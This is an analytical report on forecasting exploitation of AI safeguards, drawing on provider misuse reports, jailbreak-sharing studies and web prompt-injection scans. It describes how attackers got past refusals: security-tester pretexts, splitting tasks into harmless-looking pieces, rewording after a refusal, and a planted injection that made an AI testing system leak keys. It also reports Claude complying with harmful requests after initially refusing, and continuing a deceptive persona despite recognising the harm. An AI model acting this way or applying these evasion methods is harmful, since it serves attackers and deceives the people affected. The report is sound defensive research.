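Almost all the movement was from low to medium. The telecoms company Verizon analysed 793 of the same accounts for its annual data breach study, *2026 DBIR* (2026), and reports that fewer than 1% were high or critical. The share above the medium cut-off rose from a third to just over half, so the cut-off must be close to where most accounts score, and a small general rise in scores would move many accounts across it. If the scores followed a bell curve with an assumed standard deviation of 8 points, an average rise of less than five points would produce that change.

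People's requests changed much less than the scores did. The median account used 16 methods in both halves, and the most common methods stayed the same. Observations of account discovery (finding out what user accounts exist on a compromised system) rose 8.9%, and those of automated data theft rose 6.2%. Observations of building attack tools fell 12%, and those of phishing fell 8.6%. All these shifts are in the direction Guru and colleagues describe, from preparation towards work inside a victim's network, but they are small next to the 1.7-fold increase in accounts scored medium or higher.

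Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may have contributed to the higher scores in the second half. Anthropic may have caught more of the serious accounts, or the same conduct may have earned a higher score. The impact part of the score draws on Anthropic's safety classifiers, and Verizon lists the number of detection hits among the signals behind the ratings. If Anthropic added classifiers during the year, an account from March 2026 could score higher than an identical one from March 2025. Guru and colleagues reply that more people, including some with little or moderate skill, were asking for help with live operations. That is better evidence than the scores, though it also depends on which accounts Anthropic caught.

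Next year's comparison will be even harder because Anthropic is expanding its classifiers to catch methods associated with high scores. The next sample should therefore contain more high-scoring accounts even if attackers don't change their behavior.

### Skill and breadth say little about the score

Attackers' skill and the number of methods they use, the two things investigators have usually judged them by, were only weakly correlated with the risk score. Guru and colleagues found a correlation of 0.28 between skill and the rest of the score (they removed skill from the score so as not to compare it with itself) and 0.27 between the number of methods and the score. Each therefore accounts for only 7% or 8% of the variation.

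Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) gives a more direct comparison. The least skilled people in the sample used about 16 methods on average, and the most skilled used about 20. The account with the maximum risk score of 100, which belonged to a state-sponsored espionage campaign, used 30, but several low-risk accounts used more. Guru and colleagues think the campaign was so dangerous because its operators built software around Claude that let Claude carry out successive stages of an attack with little human help.

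The true link with skill may be stronger than 0.28, for two reasons. First, Claude inferred each person's skill from prompts, and an expert in a hurry may type the same short request as a beginner. Errors like this tend to weaken a correlation. Second, the way accounts enter the sample may weaken it further. If Anthropic notices only people who are skilled or make alarming requests, then every unskilled person in the sample made an alarming request, and this group will look riskier than unskilled people in general.

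A weak correlation with this score also does not show that beginners succeed as often as experts, because the score does not measure success. For forecasters, the result mainly shows that the number of methods an attacker uses is a weak predictor of how worried Anthropic's investigators will be.

Lateral movement was the best marker of a high score. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. This link may be partly circular, because investigators judged an account's impact from the same activity that was classified using ATT&CK.

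### Comparing requests with real breaches

Verizon compared these requests with its dataset of more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches, which Anthropic could not do. Of the methods people sought from Claude for getting into a victim's systems, 44% were forms of phishing and 32% involved exploiting software vulnerabilities. Yet attackers got in by phishing in 16% of the breaches, the same share as the year before. Verizon suggests that AI help may not be making phishing more successful against organisations, but says it cannot measure fraud against individuals.

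A constant share is weak evidence for this, however. If AI made every method of breaking in more productive by the same proportion, the shares would stay the same while the number of victims rose. The two datasets also overlap for only about nine months. Still, the comparison is a useful warning that the kind of help requested most may not do the most damage.

Verizon also checked whether people were using Claude for unusual attacks by counting how many known malicious programs already used each method they had sought help with. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of observations involved methods with one known example or none. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) similarly reported that threat actors among its own users "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to move faster. Verizon's test could not have found a new method, because ATT&CK lists only methods that are already known. But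 if most misuse speeds up familiar work, the capability gain from a jailbreak depends on how much time it saves, and somebody who already has a working tool may not bother to learn a jailbreak.

### Enforcement totals

The 832 accounts are a tiny part of all the accounts Anthropic bans. It published half-yearly totals first in *Platform Security* (2025), then in the August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026 editions of *System Trust and Reporting*.

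| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals |
|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 |

The study period includes all of the second half of 2025, so the 832 accounts are at most six in every 10,000 that Anthropic banned. Most of the other bans probably had nothing to do with hacking. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* lists opening an account from an unsupported country as one reason for a ban, for example. Anthropic does not publish how many bans were for cyber misuse, so outsiders cannot tell whether the 832 accounts are most of the serious cases or a small fraction.

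For the same reason, the nearly eightfold rise in early 2026 is hard to interpret. It could come from more misuse, more users, more fake accounts created in bulk or stricter enforcement. The appeals give a small clue to the cause. Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans on appeal in that period, about 11% of the appeals it received, compared with 1,700, or about 3%, in the previous half-year. Either it was banning more people by mistake or it had become more willing to reverse mistaken bans.

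OpenAI counts networks rather than accounts, and it disrupted and reported more than 40 of them between February 2024 and October 2025. A network could be a handful of accounts or hundreds. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of banned accounts in detail but doesn't give the number of accounts in either. The number of networks also depends on how many investigations OpenAI completes and chooses to publish, so it reflects the size of the investigating team more than the amount of misuse.

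Both companies also count the reports they make to NCMEC, the US clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives 126,597 reports for January to June 2026, and Anthropic gives 15,079 for the same period. Each report refers to a specific event with a fairly clear definition, but OpenAI warns that several reports may concern the same user or the same piece of content. Of Anthropic's reports, 12,614 came from matching files against known illegal images, which catches people uploading old material but doesn't show whether a safeguard failed.

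Meta reports in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that between November 2025 and January 2026 it removed from Facebook and Instagram over 344,000 advertisements for apps that make fake nude images of real people. This is evidence of a market for such images, and so of interest in any flaw that would let a mainstream model produce them, but it does not measure misuse of Meta's AI models.

### Counts without a denominator

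These figures are all counts. Turning them into rates would require the total number of accounts or conversations, which Anthropic does not publish alongside its bans. The percentages in the 832-account study are shares of people Anthropic had already caught, so the finding that two-thirds of them wrote malware does not show how many of Claude's users do.

OpenAI has published one ratio, an estimate that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. This is closer to a rate, but it compares two uses with each other and doesn't give either one's share of all conversations. It also probably understates use by scammers, who have good reason to disguise their requests as ordinary marketing, while a person who pastes in a suspicious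 text message and asks if it is a scam is easy to count.

A forecaster who wants a base rate for jailbreaks needs the total number of known techniques, including those that nobody has used for harm. No provider has published that number. The total number of users would help with the separate question of how common misuse is.

### The missing link between the misuse and the flaw

The bigger obstacle is that the study classifies what people did with Claude, not how they got Claude to do it. In a hypothetical group of 100 accounts that wrote malware, 50 simply asked for it, 30 claimed to be authorized security testers, 15 split the job into harmless-looking pieces, and 5 pasted in a jailbreak from a forum. All 100 would go under ATT&CK's one entry for developing malware. If Anthropic then tightened its filters and the 50 who simply asked switched to the forum jailbreak, the number of accounts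 using it would rise from 5 to 55. A forecaster with only the ATT&CK count would miss this increase, because the count would still be 100.

The published counts also combine requests that Claude fulfilled with those it refused, so they do not show how often anyone exploited a flaw. The "vulnerability" part of the risk score rates how much the model could help and through which interface, but does not identify the weakness that let a request through.

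| What a predictor needs | EPSS attack records | Anthropic's published study |
|---|---|---|
| Which flaw the attacker used | CVE number | Not given |
| When | To the day | By half of the study period |
| Flaws that nobody used | Every other published CVE | Not given |
| Number of cases | Attacks on about 12,000 CVEs a month | 832 accounts in a year |
| Independent observers | Several security companies | None |

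Anthropic could fill in much of the first row, because its investigators had the prompts and 832 accounts are few enough to label by hand with the technique used and the model version. Guru and colleagues found that ATT&CK lacked entries for the behaviour that set the most dangerous accounts apart, such as letting an AI agent choose its next move during an attack, and they are discussing additions with MITRE. With those additions, ATT&CK would describe attacks better, but it would still not cover how an attacker got past the model's safeguards.

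The number of cases would still be small. If one in ten of the 832 accounts had used a recognisable jailbreak (again an invented share), there would be about seven cases a month, spread over many techniques and several versions of Claude. Most techniques would have one case or none, and it would take years to learn whether a forecast of 10% was better than one of 5%.

### Accounts the figures leave out

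Keeping only well-documented accounts probably matters as much as the limits of detection. Someone Anthropic bans after one alarming question leaves little to classify, while someone who works with Claude for weeks leaves a long record, so the typical banned hacker may use far fewer than 16 methods. The filter could also help explain why 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code, since a coding agent logs every command it runs, while a chat about malware gives investigators much less evidence.

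The study also treats each account as one actor, though OpenAI regularly finds several accounts behind one operation. An operation may also use several companies' models, as OpenAI notes in its February 2026 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, citing an influence operator who did. A person who plans an attack with one company's model and writes the code with another's may not stand out to either company.

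The law firm Mishcon de Reya concludes in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) that Anthropic's data probably understates what the most capable attackers are doing. Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and skilled attackers may choose another provider or an open-weight model. That conclusion seems right, but the filter for detail biases the sample in the opposite direction by dropping the least active attackers. With people missing at both ends, the sample's average could be too high or too low.

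The choice of model can also make a flaw look safer than it is. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic says the people it caught used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. It found no misuse of its stronger Fable and Mythos models apart from one case of distillation, or training another model on their outputs. Anthropic credits the safeguards on those models for limiting harmful cyber use. But the models may also have been available for less time or had fewer users, or Anthropic may have missed cases, so the lack of other detected misuse does not prove that attackers have no interest in the strongest models.

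Nobody knows how many attackers have moved to models that no provider can monitor. OpenAI notes that China's strategy for covert online operations favours Chinese open-weight models run on local machines. Yet the operators behind both clusters it described in June used ChatGPT through connections that disguised their location, and OpenAI could not explain why they chose it. If future operators use local models instead, OpenAI's count will fall even if just as many operators are active.

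## Case reports of state and criminal use

The 832-account study covers what people wanted from Claude but not how they got it, which case reports sometimes explain. Anthropic and OpenAI have published dozens of these reports on spies, criminals and propagandists they caught and banned. Anthropic gives most of these groups a code beginning with GTG, for "Generative Threat Group".

### Intruders with a cover story

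In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign by GTG-1002, which it identifies as a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group attacked about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

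The operators built a system around Claude Code that divided each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave the jobs to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The operators also claimed to work for real security firms and to be running defensive tests, and Anthropic considers this pretext the key to the campaign. Humans chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It sometimes reported passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

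The campaign went on long enough to trigger Anthropic's detection systems, and the company then spent ten days mapping it and banning accounts. Anthropic did not publish network addresses or file names that other companies could search for in their own records.

A lone criminal, GTG-2002, had used almost the same pretext earlier that year. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes how this person used Claude Code in a data-theft campaign that may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and demanded ransoms of $75,000 to more than $500,000. The criminal claimed to be testing networks under official support contracts, and put this claim in a file of standing instructions that Claude Code consults as it works. Anthropic's investigators found the case through ad hoc searches and later built automatic detection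 for it.

The pretext of being a security tester is hard to block because real testers make the same claim. A provider that refused everyone who made it would lose those testers as customers, and one that demanded proof would need a way to check it.

### GTG-20006, a Russian-aligned operation

The fullest account of a state operation in the September 2026 report does not explain how the operators got Claude's help. Anthropic says the methods and targets of GTG-20006 match Russian state espionage, and that its attribution agrees with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian hacking group. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and was particularly interested in military drones. In one operation it copied the mailboxes of at least two drone component makers. In another it broke into at least three companies that run hotel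 Wi-Fi, so that it could send guests to servers offering malware for their phones and laptops.

GTG-20006 used AI at every stage, from researching targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Its most unusual tool was a set of AI agents that checked whether security products detected the group's malware and, if so, altered and rebuilt it until they no longer did. Detection normally forces attackers to write something new, and this process greatly reduces the work involved. If it becomes common, the malware records that EPSS now uses may miss more attacks.

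Anthropic names the group's malware and gives one operator's online handle, "JackPoterz". But it doesn't disclose what the operators told Claude, whether Claude ever refused, or how Anthropic found them. It says the cyber operations in the report used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but not which model this group used. Forecasters therefore have a well-documented case of exploitation without a description of the flaw.

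### Working around a refusal

An Iranian developer whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-30006 used free accounts to build malware and fake login pages aimed at people inside Iran. Claude refused nine in ten of the openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less effective when the developer split the work into ordinary-looking web-development tasks spread over smaller sessions.

Some users responded to Claude's refusals by rewording the request or asking again. GTG-84005, an Istanbul company, was using Claude to build a platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia. When Claude refused a request, the company negotiated milder wording and continued building. In China, a user linked to a police academy asked for a report on "stability maintenance", the state's term for suppressing dissent. Claude initially refused, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens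 to target.

Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas on dating apps run by a Chinese studio, GTG-15001, talked to at least 25,000 people who had been told that the service was fully human. The studio hardly needed to disguise its requests, because its instructions to Claude resembled those of any companion app. Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled. In a few, it recognised the harm in its reasoning but continued anyway. The fraud lay in the business around the conversations, so a classifier that judged each conversation separately would have had little evidence of it.

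OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who, in October 2025, asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI found memes and a hashtag on social media that matched the plan, but almost nobody had viewed them.

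A refusal can reduce harm even if the person finds another way to get help. In May 2026, Anthropic discovered a researcher outside the US planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Its classifiers block such work on its stronger models, so the researcher used the older Claude Sonnet 4 and then Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these models gave mainly clerical help, and it does not claim the researcher meant harm.

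### A tally of 57 cases

The table below covers the cases in Anthropic's reports of August 2025, November 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), and OpenAI's February 2026 report. It leaves out nine cases: seven distillation campaigns by AI companies, a reseller that passed off another model as Claude, and a North Korean group that Anthropic banned before it had entered any prompts. The table counts each case once, under the method that the reporting company describes most specifically, though a few cases could arguably go under another method.

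| How the actor got help | Cases | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that looked harmless, whole or in pieces | 11 | 19% | GTG-30006, Iranian malware |
| Rewording or insisting after the model objected | 4 | 7% | GTG-84005, Malaysian elections |
| False pretext | 3 | 5% | GTG-1002, Chinese espionage |
| Stolen access | 3 | 5% | GTG-50029, hacktivist |
| Taking blocked work to another model or tool | 3 | 5% | Bird flu researcher |
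| No obstacle, because the safeguards allowed the work | 3 | 5% | Research on venoms |
| A named public jailbreak | 0 | 0% | None |
| Not stated | 30 | 53% | GTG-20006, Russian espionage |

Even when a report states the method, it does not always identify a flaw. GTG-50029, a French-speaking hacktivist, got into at least 14 organisations while targeting European political parties, media and think tanks. The hacktivist used stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use Claude. The theft explains who paid for the computing and why the traffic blended in with a real customer's, but not why Claude helped to write an exploit for websites. Including the three cases of stolen access, 33 of the 57 reports identify no flaw that a forecaster could record.

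One theft of keys did begin with an identifiable flaw. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, planted instructions in material that an AI vendor's automated testing system processed, and the system disclosed the keys it held. This successful prompt injection targeted a company's testing system rather than a person chatting with an assistant. The criminal then tried similar attacks on about thirty AI companies in four days.

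Some of the cases where the report doesn't say whether a jailbreak was used may not have needed one. A user in Bangladesh who mass-produced false stories about politicians named the program that sent requests to Claude "fake_news_3.py". A worker in a Cambodian scam centre asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave "scammer" as an occupation. People who expected to be refused would probably have been more discreet, though neither company says whether its model refused.

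### Is "which jailbreak?" the right question?

Criminals may use public jailbreaks despite the zero in the table. More than half of the cases give no method, and companies have good reason not to name a jailbreak that works. The reports also favour long, elaborate operations, so they may leave out someone who pastes a prompt from a forum, sets off a classifier and loses the account the same day.

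Still, where the reports do explain how people got help, the methods are mostly ordinary persuasion. These are jailbreak techniques in the broad sense, but a provider can predict them without a forecasting model. In the next 30 days, some criminal will almost certainly claim to be a security tester, and another will split a task into smaller requests. Such forecasts would come true every month, but they wouldn't help the provider decide what to fix.

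The value of a fix depends on how many people have another way to get the same help, and on how much worse that way is. Suppose 100 people would use a certain technique for harm next month, and the provider blocks it. If 80 of them reword the request, split it up or go to another model, the fix stops only 20, even if the forecast of exploitation was perfectly accurate. The bird flu researcher's second choice was considerably worse, while doing without ChatGPT seems to have hindered the campaign against Takaichi only a little.

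In distillation, however, attackers do choose among jailbreaks much as EPSS assumes they choose among software vulnerabilities. Anthropic hides Claude's full reasoning partly to make its answers less useful for training rival models. It caught one AI company running a test of more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting that reasoning. Most failed, and the company then used the ones that worked in a larger campaign. A predictor needs a list of techniques, including the failures, and a record of which ones the attacker went on to use. Anthropic's logs of that test presumably contain both, but they cover one well-funded attacker with one narrow aim, so they would be of little help in predicting what a fraudster might choose.

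Forecasting particular jailbreaks probably matters most for models with the strongest safeguards. If a model still refuses when a request is reworded, split up or given a cover story, any technique that works is valuable, and people who want that model's abilities have few alternatives. But these models have the fewest known cases.

### The absence of Fable and Mythos

Fable and the Mythos-class models appear in only one of the September 2026 cases, a distillation campaign. At least five explanations fit this, and most have some evidence behind them.

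The distillation case probably involves Zhipu, a Chinese AI company that sells its models abroad as Z.ai. Zhipu first tried to extract Fable's hacking abilities, gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results, and moved to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's top model. Anthropic observed employees switching expressly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. This is the best evidence that Fable's safeguards worked, since the attacker wanted the stronger model but left because of its defences. It is one case, though, and Zhipu wanted training data rather than help with a live attack.

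Few people had access to the Mythos models, which the general public can't use. GTG-50020 spent much of its campaign trying more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. This suggests that it strongly wanted access and was stopped by something other than refusals.

There was little time to investigate misuse of Fable 5, which Anthropic launched during 2026, partway through the period the report covers (December 2025 to August 2026). Investigations also take time. One operation in the August 2025 report, an apparent Chinese espionage campaign against Vietnam, had lasted nine months.

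**Anthropic missed some misuse.** At least five of the 57 cases began with a tip from outside the company that reported them, such as from another AI company or a group of journalists. Some customers have agreements under which Anthropic does not keep their data. A platform for virologists in countries where Anthropic does not operate used a service covered by such an agreement to hide what its users were asking.

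**Attackers did not need the strongest models.** Anthropic says none of the cyber operations depended on an entirely new technique. If Opus can scan networks and sort stolen mail well enough, an attacker has little reason to pay more for a stronger model or risk being blocked by its stricter classifier.

Whether Fable's short availability explains its absence from the tally depends on its share of misuse during that time, which is unknown. As a rough calculation, suppose Fable was available for a third of the period and accounted for a tenth of all misuse while it was available. About 1.2 of the 36 cases from September 2026 would then be expected to involve Fable, and there would be a 30% chance of seeing none, so the absence would need no special explanation. If Fable instead accounted for 40% of misuse while it was available, as it might if it were popular and no harder to abuse than other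 models, the chance of seeing none would fall below 1%, and short exposure alone could not account for the absence. Anthropic's report does not give Fable's share of its traffic, which would be a starting point for choosing between these figures.

The safeguards probably explain part of the low count, given Zhipu's retreat and the bird flu researcher's use of weaker models. But a forecaster should not infer from it that the next Fable jailbreak is unlikely to be exploited, because a jailbreak that defeats the safeguards may remove the reason the count is low.

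### Why the cases are not a sample

Anthropic says the September 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. It described its March 2025 cases as "representative of broader patterns", although it had chosen them because they clearly illustrated emerging trends. Because both sets were selected, neither can supply a base rate. The biology cases give some idea of how much the selection leaves out. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

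The companies are also describing their own products. A story about a spy who did most of an attack with Claude makes Claude look powerful, and one about an attacker who gave up on Fable makes its safeguards look strong. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese companies it accuses of distillation. These interests don't make the accounts false. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) notes that three US security agencies made a similar accusation in the same week as Anthropic's report, though the agencies may have drawn on information from the AI companies. Admissions of failure are more convincing than claims of success because a company gains little from inventing a failure. Anthropic concedes, for example, that its safeguards against surveillance work were inconsistent and that Claude complied across many sessions in one case.

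Claims about how much AI helped are especially hard to verify. Anthropic does not publish the data behind its estimate that Claude did 80% to 90% of GTG-1002's tactical work. OpenAI made a more direct comparison in one case, where a Russian-linked user had ChatGPT write seven posts from a single prompt and six later appeared on different X accounts. One got more than 150,000 views and another got 57. OpenAI concluded that the accounts' follower counts mattered more than the use of AI to write the posts.

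Some evidence comes from the criminals themselves. The Cambodian romance scammers' messages suggested that they were handling hundreds of victims at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either claim, and people who report to a boss have reason to exaggerate. Careless operators are also more likely to appear in reports because they are easier to identify. Several Iranian propagandists, for example, hid their location from Anthropic but then named their institutions in conversation with Claude, which helped to identify them.

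Outsiders can check parts of these cases. Microsoft published its own account of GTG-20006's attack through hotel Wi-Fi in July 2026. Malware that a Russian-speaking developer made with Claude appeared within two hours on VirusTotal, a public service for scanning suspicious files. In both cases, though, outsiders could see the attack or the malware but not the conversation that produced it.

Press coverage adds little independent evidence. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) mostly retells Anthropic's report and adds some remarks that Anthropic's head of threat intelligence made to other outlets. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, has an entry on the March 2025 cases that lists Anthropic's post alongside articles based on it, so the listed sources are not separate confirmations.

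### The case for publishing selectively

Providers have good reasons for leaving details out of case reports. A jailbreak that worked on Claude may work on other companies' models, and nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. If a report explains how investigators found one group, other groups can learn what to avoid. GTG-20006 had already automated changes to its malware to avoid detection, and a list of what Anthropic can detect would surely have been useful to the company that tested 12,000 techniques. Publishing names can also harm people who may be innocent. Anthropic withheld the institutions, the countries and some technical details in its biology cases because the people involved are working scientists and it does not assert that they intended harm.

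These reasons apply less to the broad category of method. An attacker learns almost nothing from "claimed to be an authorised tester", and Anthropic has already given this kind of information for half of its 50 cases in the tally. If it reported the category, the model, the month and whether the model complied in every case, outsiders could begin to count how often people exploit each weakness. Even this carries a risk, because attackers may infer from a method's absence that the provider can't see it. Publishing the figures some months late would reduce that risk for hosted models, because the provider can change their safeguards in the meantime.

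The companies already share details with each other that they keep from the public. A tip from OpenAI about suspicious activity on its platform led Anthropic to a Kenyan operation that was mass-producing fake grassroots posts. An outside body with similar access to several providers' cases could classify them by the same rules and publish only the totals.

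## Jailbreaks and planted instructions found in public

Without a provider's help, outsiders can watch people trade jailbreaks on forums and search web pages for instructions aimed at AI agents. EPSS uses both signs that an attack may come, such as published attack code, and records of actual attacks. Shared jailbreaks resemble the early signs, while planted instructions are the closest public evidence to attack records, because someone has put them where a victim's agent might read them.

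### Jailbreak sharing in ChatGPT's first year

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people shared between December 2022 and December 2023. They used 14 sources: Reddit forums, groups on the chat service Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. They generally counted a prompt as a jailbreak if the people or site sharing it had labelled it as one, and three reviewers checked a sample of 400. They classified 1,405 of the prompts (9.3%) as jailbreaks.

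Most people who shared the jailbreaks were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that posted them, 632 posted only one. Just 28 accounts stayed active for more than 100 days, and the busiest of these refined 36 prompts on Discord over 250 days.

Shen and colleagues then sorted the jailbreaks into 131 groups by similar wording. Each group, which they call a "community", is a set of prompts and is roughly what a forecaster would call a technique. Nine in ten groups contained fewer than nine prompts, and these small groups lasted 42 days on average. The 11 larger ones lasted 208 days and spread to seven sources. These lifetimes run from the first post to the last, so they measure how long people kept sharing a technique, which may differ from how long it worked.

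To find out which prompts worked, the team asked models 390 questions that broke OpenAI's rules, five times with each of 55 prompts from the larger groups. They also tested 129 prompts from the smaller groups. The table gives the share of questions that each of three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 answered.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Larger groups, average | Larger groups, best prompt | Smaller groups, average | Smaller groups, best prompt |
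|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

(The first column is high because the forbidden topics included legal advice and political campaigning, which the model rarely refused. On illegal activity, the March version answered 5% of questions without a jailbreak and 52% with one.)

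The widely shared prompts worked only slightly better than the obscure ones in March, and by November they worked worse. The November model also refused harmless sums when the old prompts were attached, so Shen and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had added a safeguard that recognised the prompts. It was easy to evade, as adding typos to 10% of the words raised the best prompt's success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%.

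### Shared jailbreaks since then

These models are long out of date, and later work suggests that a jailbreak copied from a forum now seldom works. *PrompTrend* (2025), a study of jailbreaks shared online, reports success rates of 2.8% for those from Discord, 2.1% for Reddit and 1.3% for the code-sharing site GitHub. These rates are far lower than those from 2023, but the tests differed, so the gap is not a measured decline. The Discord prompts succeeded more often against Claude models (3.9%) than against OpenAI's (1.6%).

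Public collections of real conversations are a limited guide to how jailbreaks are used, because they seldom show what the user wanted. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) combined six collections with 2.2 million conversations. It counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if software rated both the user's messages and the model's as toxic, which gave 36,288 cases, or 1.6%. That figure is not a rate of exploitation, because the rule includes conversations in which the user and the chatbot merely swear at each other and misses those in which a polite user obtains a phishing email. The toxic conversations were hardly more complex than ordinary ones, which is consistent with amateurs having written them.

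The forums are becoming harder to monitor. r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members when Shen and colleagues collected its posts. PiunikaWeb (2025) reports that it had more than 229,000 when Reddit banned it in December 2025, and that X was tightening its rules on jailbreaking at the same time. Some of those members have probably moved to private groups. *PrompTrend* had already found that 42.9% of jailbreaks first appeared on Discord, where many groups are invitation-only.

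Private groups can keep a technique out of public view for months. One technique in the 2023 data took 109 days to spread from Discord to prompt-sharing websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Shen and colleagues found users asking each other not to post it publicly, to avoid detection. A forecaster who relied on public forums would have missed the technique for its first three months. After the Reddit ban, a fall in the number of jailbreaks found in public could reflect less open sharing rather than fewer jailbreaks.

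### Uncensored models and resold access

Criminals can also do without jailbreaks by using a model that doesn't refuse. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a research survey, describes sellers in underground communities who market models such as WormGPT and FraudGPT for phishing and malware.

The sellers' forums contain fewer offers than the publicity about WormGPT might suggest. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of "uncensored" models (open-weight models altered so that they don't refuse requests), counted 32 listings on three underground forums. The main uses were erotic role-play, writing malicious code and hacking. The study also found 188 web applications in ordinary directories of AI tools, and 52 of them ran on uncensored models. Most offered plain chat, and some offered erotic stories. Demand for a model that never refuses is therefore an ambiguous sign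 of criminal interest, because people use the same models for erotica and for malware.

The 32 listings are advertisements, and they don't show how many buyers each product has. Sellers also have an incentive to exaggerate what their models can do. To check these claims, a researcher would have to buy the products, identify the model behind each one, and test whether it answers requests that ChatGPT refuses.

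Buyers of tools like WormGPT may well be disappointed. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines a related grey market that resells cheap access to leading models, often to customers in countries the providers don't serve. It finds deceptive claims about which model customers are getting. That market's buyers include academics, and a fraudster sold a fake WormGPT is worse off than they are because he has nobody to complain to.

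Sales may also understate use, because some forum posts explain how to build a substitute for WormGPT and include the scripts. Anyone who follows those instructions doesn't need a seller or a jailbreak. Attackers are therefore less interested in jailbreaking hosted models for tasks that an open-weight model does well enough.

### Instructions planted on web pages

The best count of planted instructions comes from Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, and reviewers then checked the matches, mostly in batches of similar ones. Only 12,075 of the 27,860 matches (43%) were real planted instructions.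 Many of the others were tutorials and articles about prompt injection.

The real injections were on 9,676 pages, or about 8 per million, and on 285 hosts, or one in 87,000. These are the closest figures to a base rate for planted instructions. Khodayari and colleagues found another 3,312 injections with Censys and Shodan, search engines for machines connected to the internet, for a total of 15,387. Because those searches targeted injections, the larger total is useful for describing them but not for estimating how common they are.

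Website operators had planted 78% of the instructions on their own sites, and the main target was crawlers that collect data for AI companies. About half were in headers, the technical messages that a server sends with a page and that browsers don't display. In all, 87% were invisible to human visitors.

The share counted as malicious depends almost entirely on the definition. The table shows totals for the full set of 15,387 under four definitions, each broader than the one before. The totals are upper limits because one instruction can have several purposes.

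| An instruction is malicious if it... | Instructions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| asks for secrets or a confidential system prompt | 13 | 0.1% |
| does that or tries to run a harmful command | up to 170 | 1.1% |
| does either of those or promotes a product, website or person | up to 1,691 | 11% |
| does any of those or disrupts the AI system in some other way | up to 10,428 | 68% |

Khodayari and colleagues class all of these purposes as offensive, but the last rule is surely too broad. Most of what it adds is instructions to produce garbage, such as strings of random numbers, and a website owner who wants to spoil the data a scraper collects is arguably defending the site. The rule that includes promotion covers job applicants who want a hiring system to rate them highly as well as businesses that want only good reviews. The 1.1% is closest to what most people would call an attack.

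Few of the planted instructions worked. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 different injections, in four formats, and the models followed the injected instructions in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). The commercial models did so in 5 of 800. Some of the smaller models failed to finish the task on long pages, which accounts for part of their apparent resistance. The test involved only summaries, and an agent that can send email or spend money might behave differently.

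### Scans by security teams

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes a similar search. Google repeated it on several editions of Common Crawl, using key phrases, then its Gemini model, then human reviewers. Most of the instructions were pranks, guidance for AI summarisers, or attempts to improve search rankings or keep AI agents away. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no totals, so this could be a rise from 50 pages to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600.

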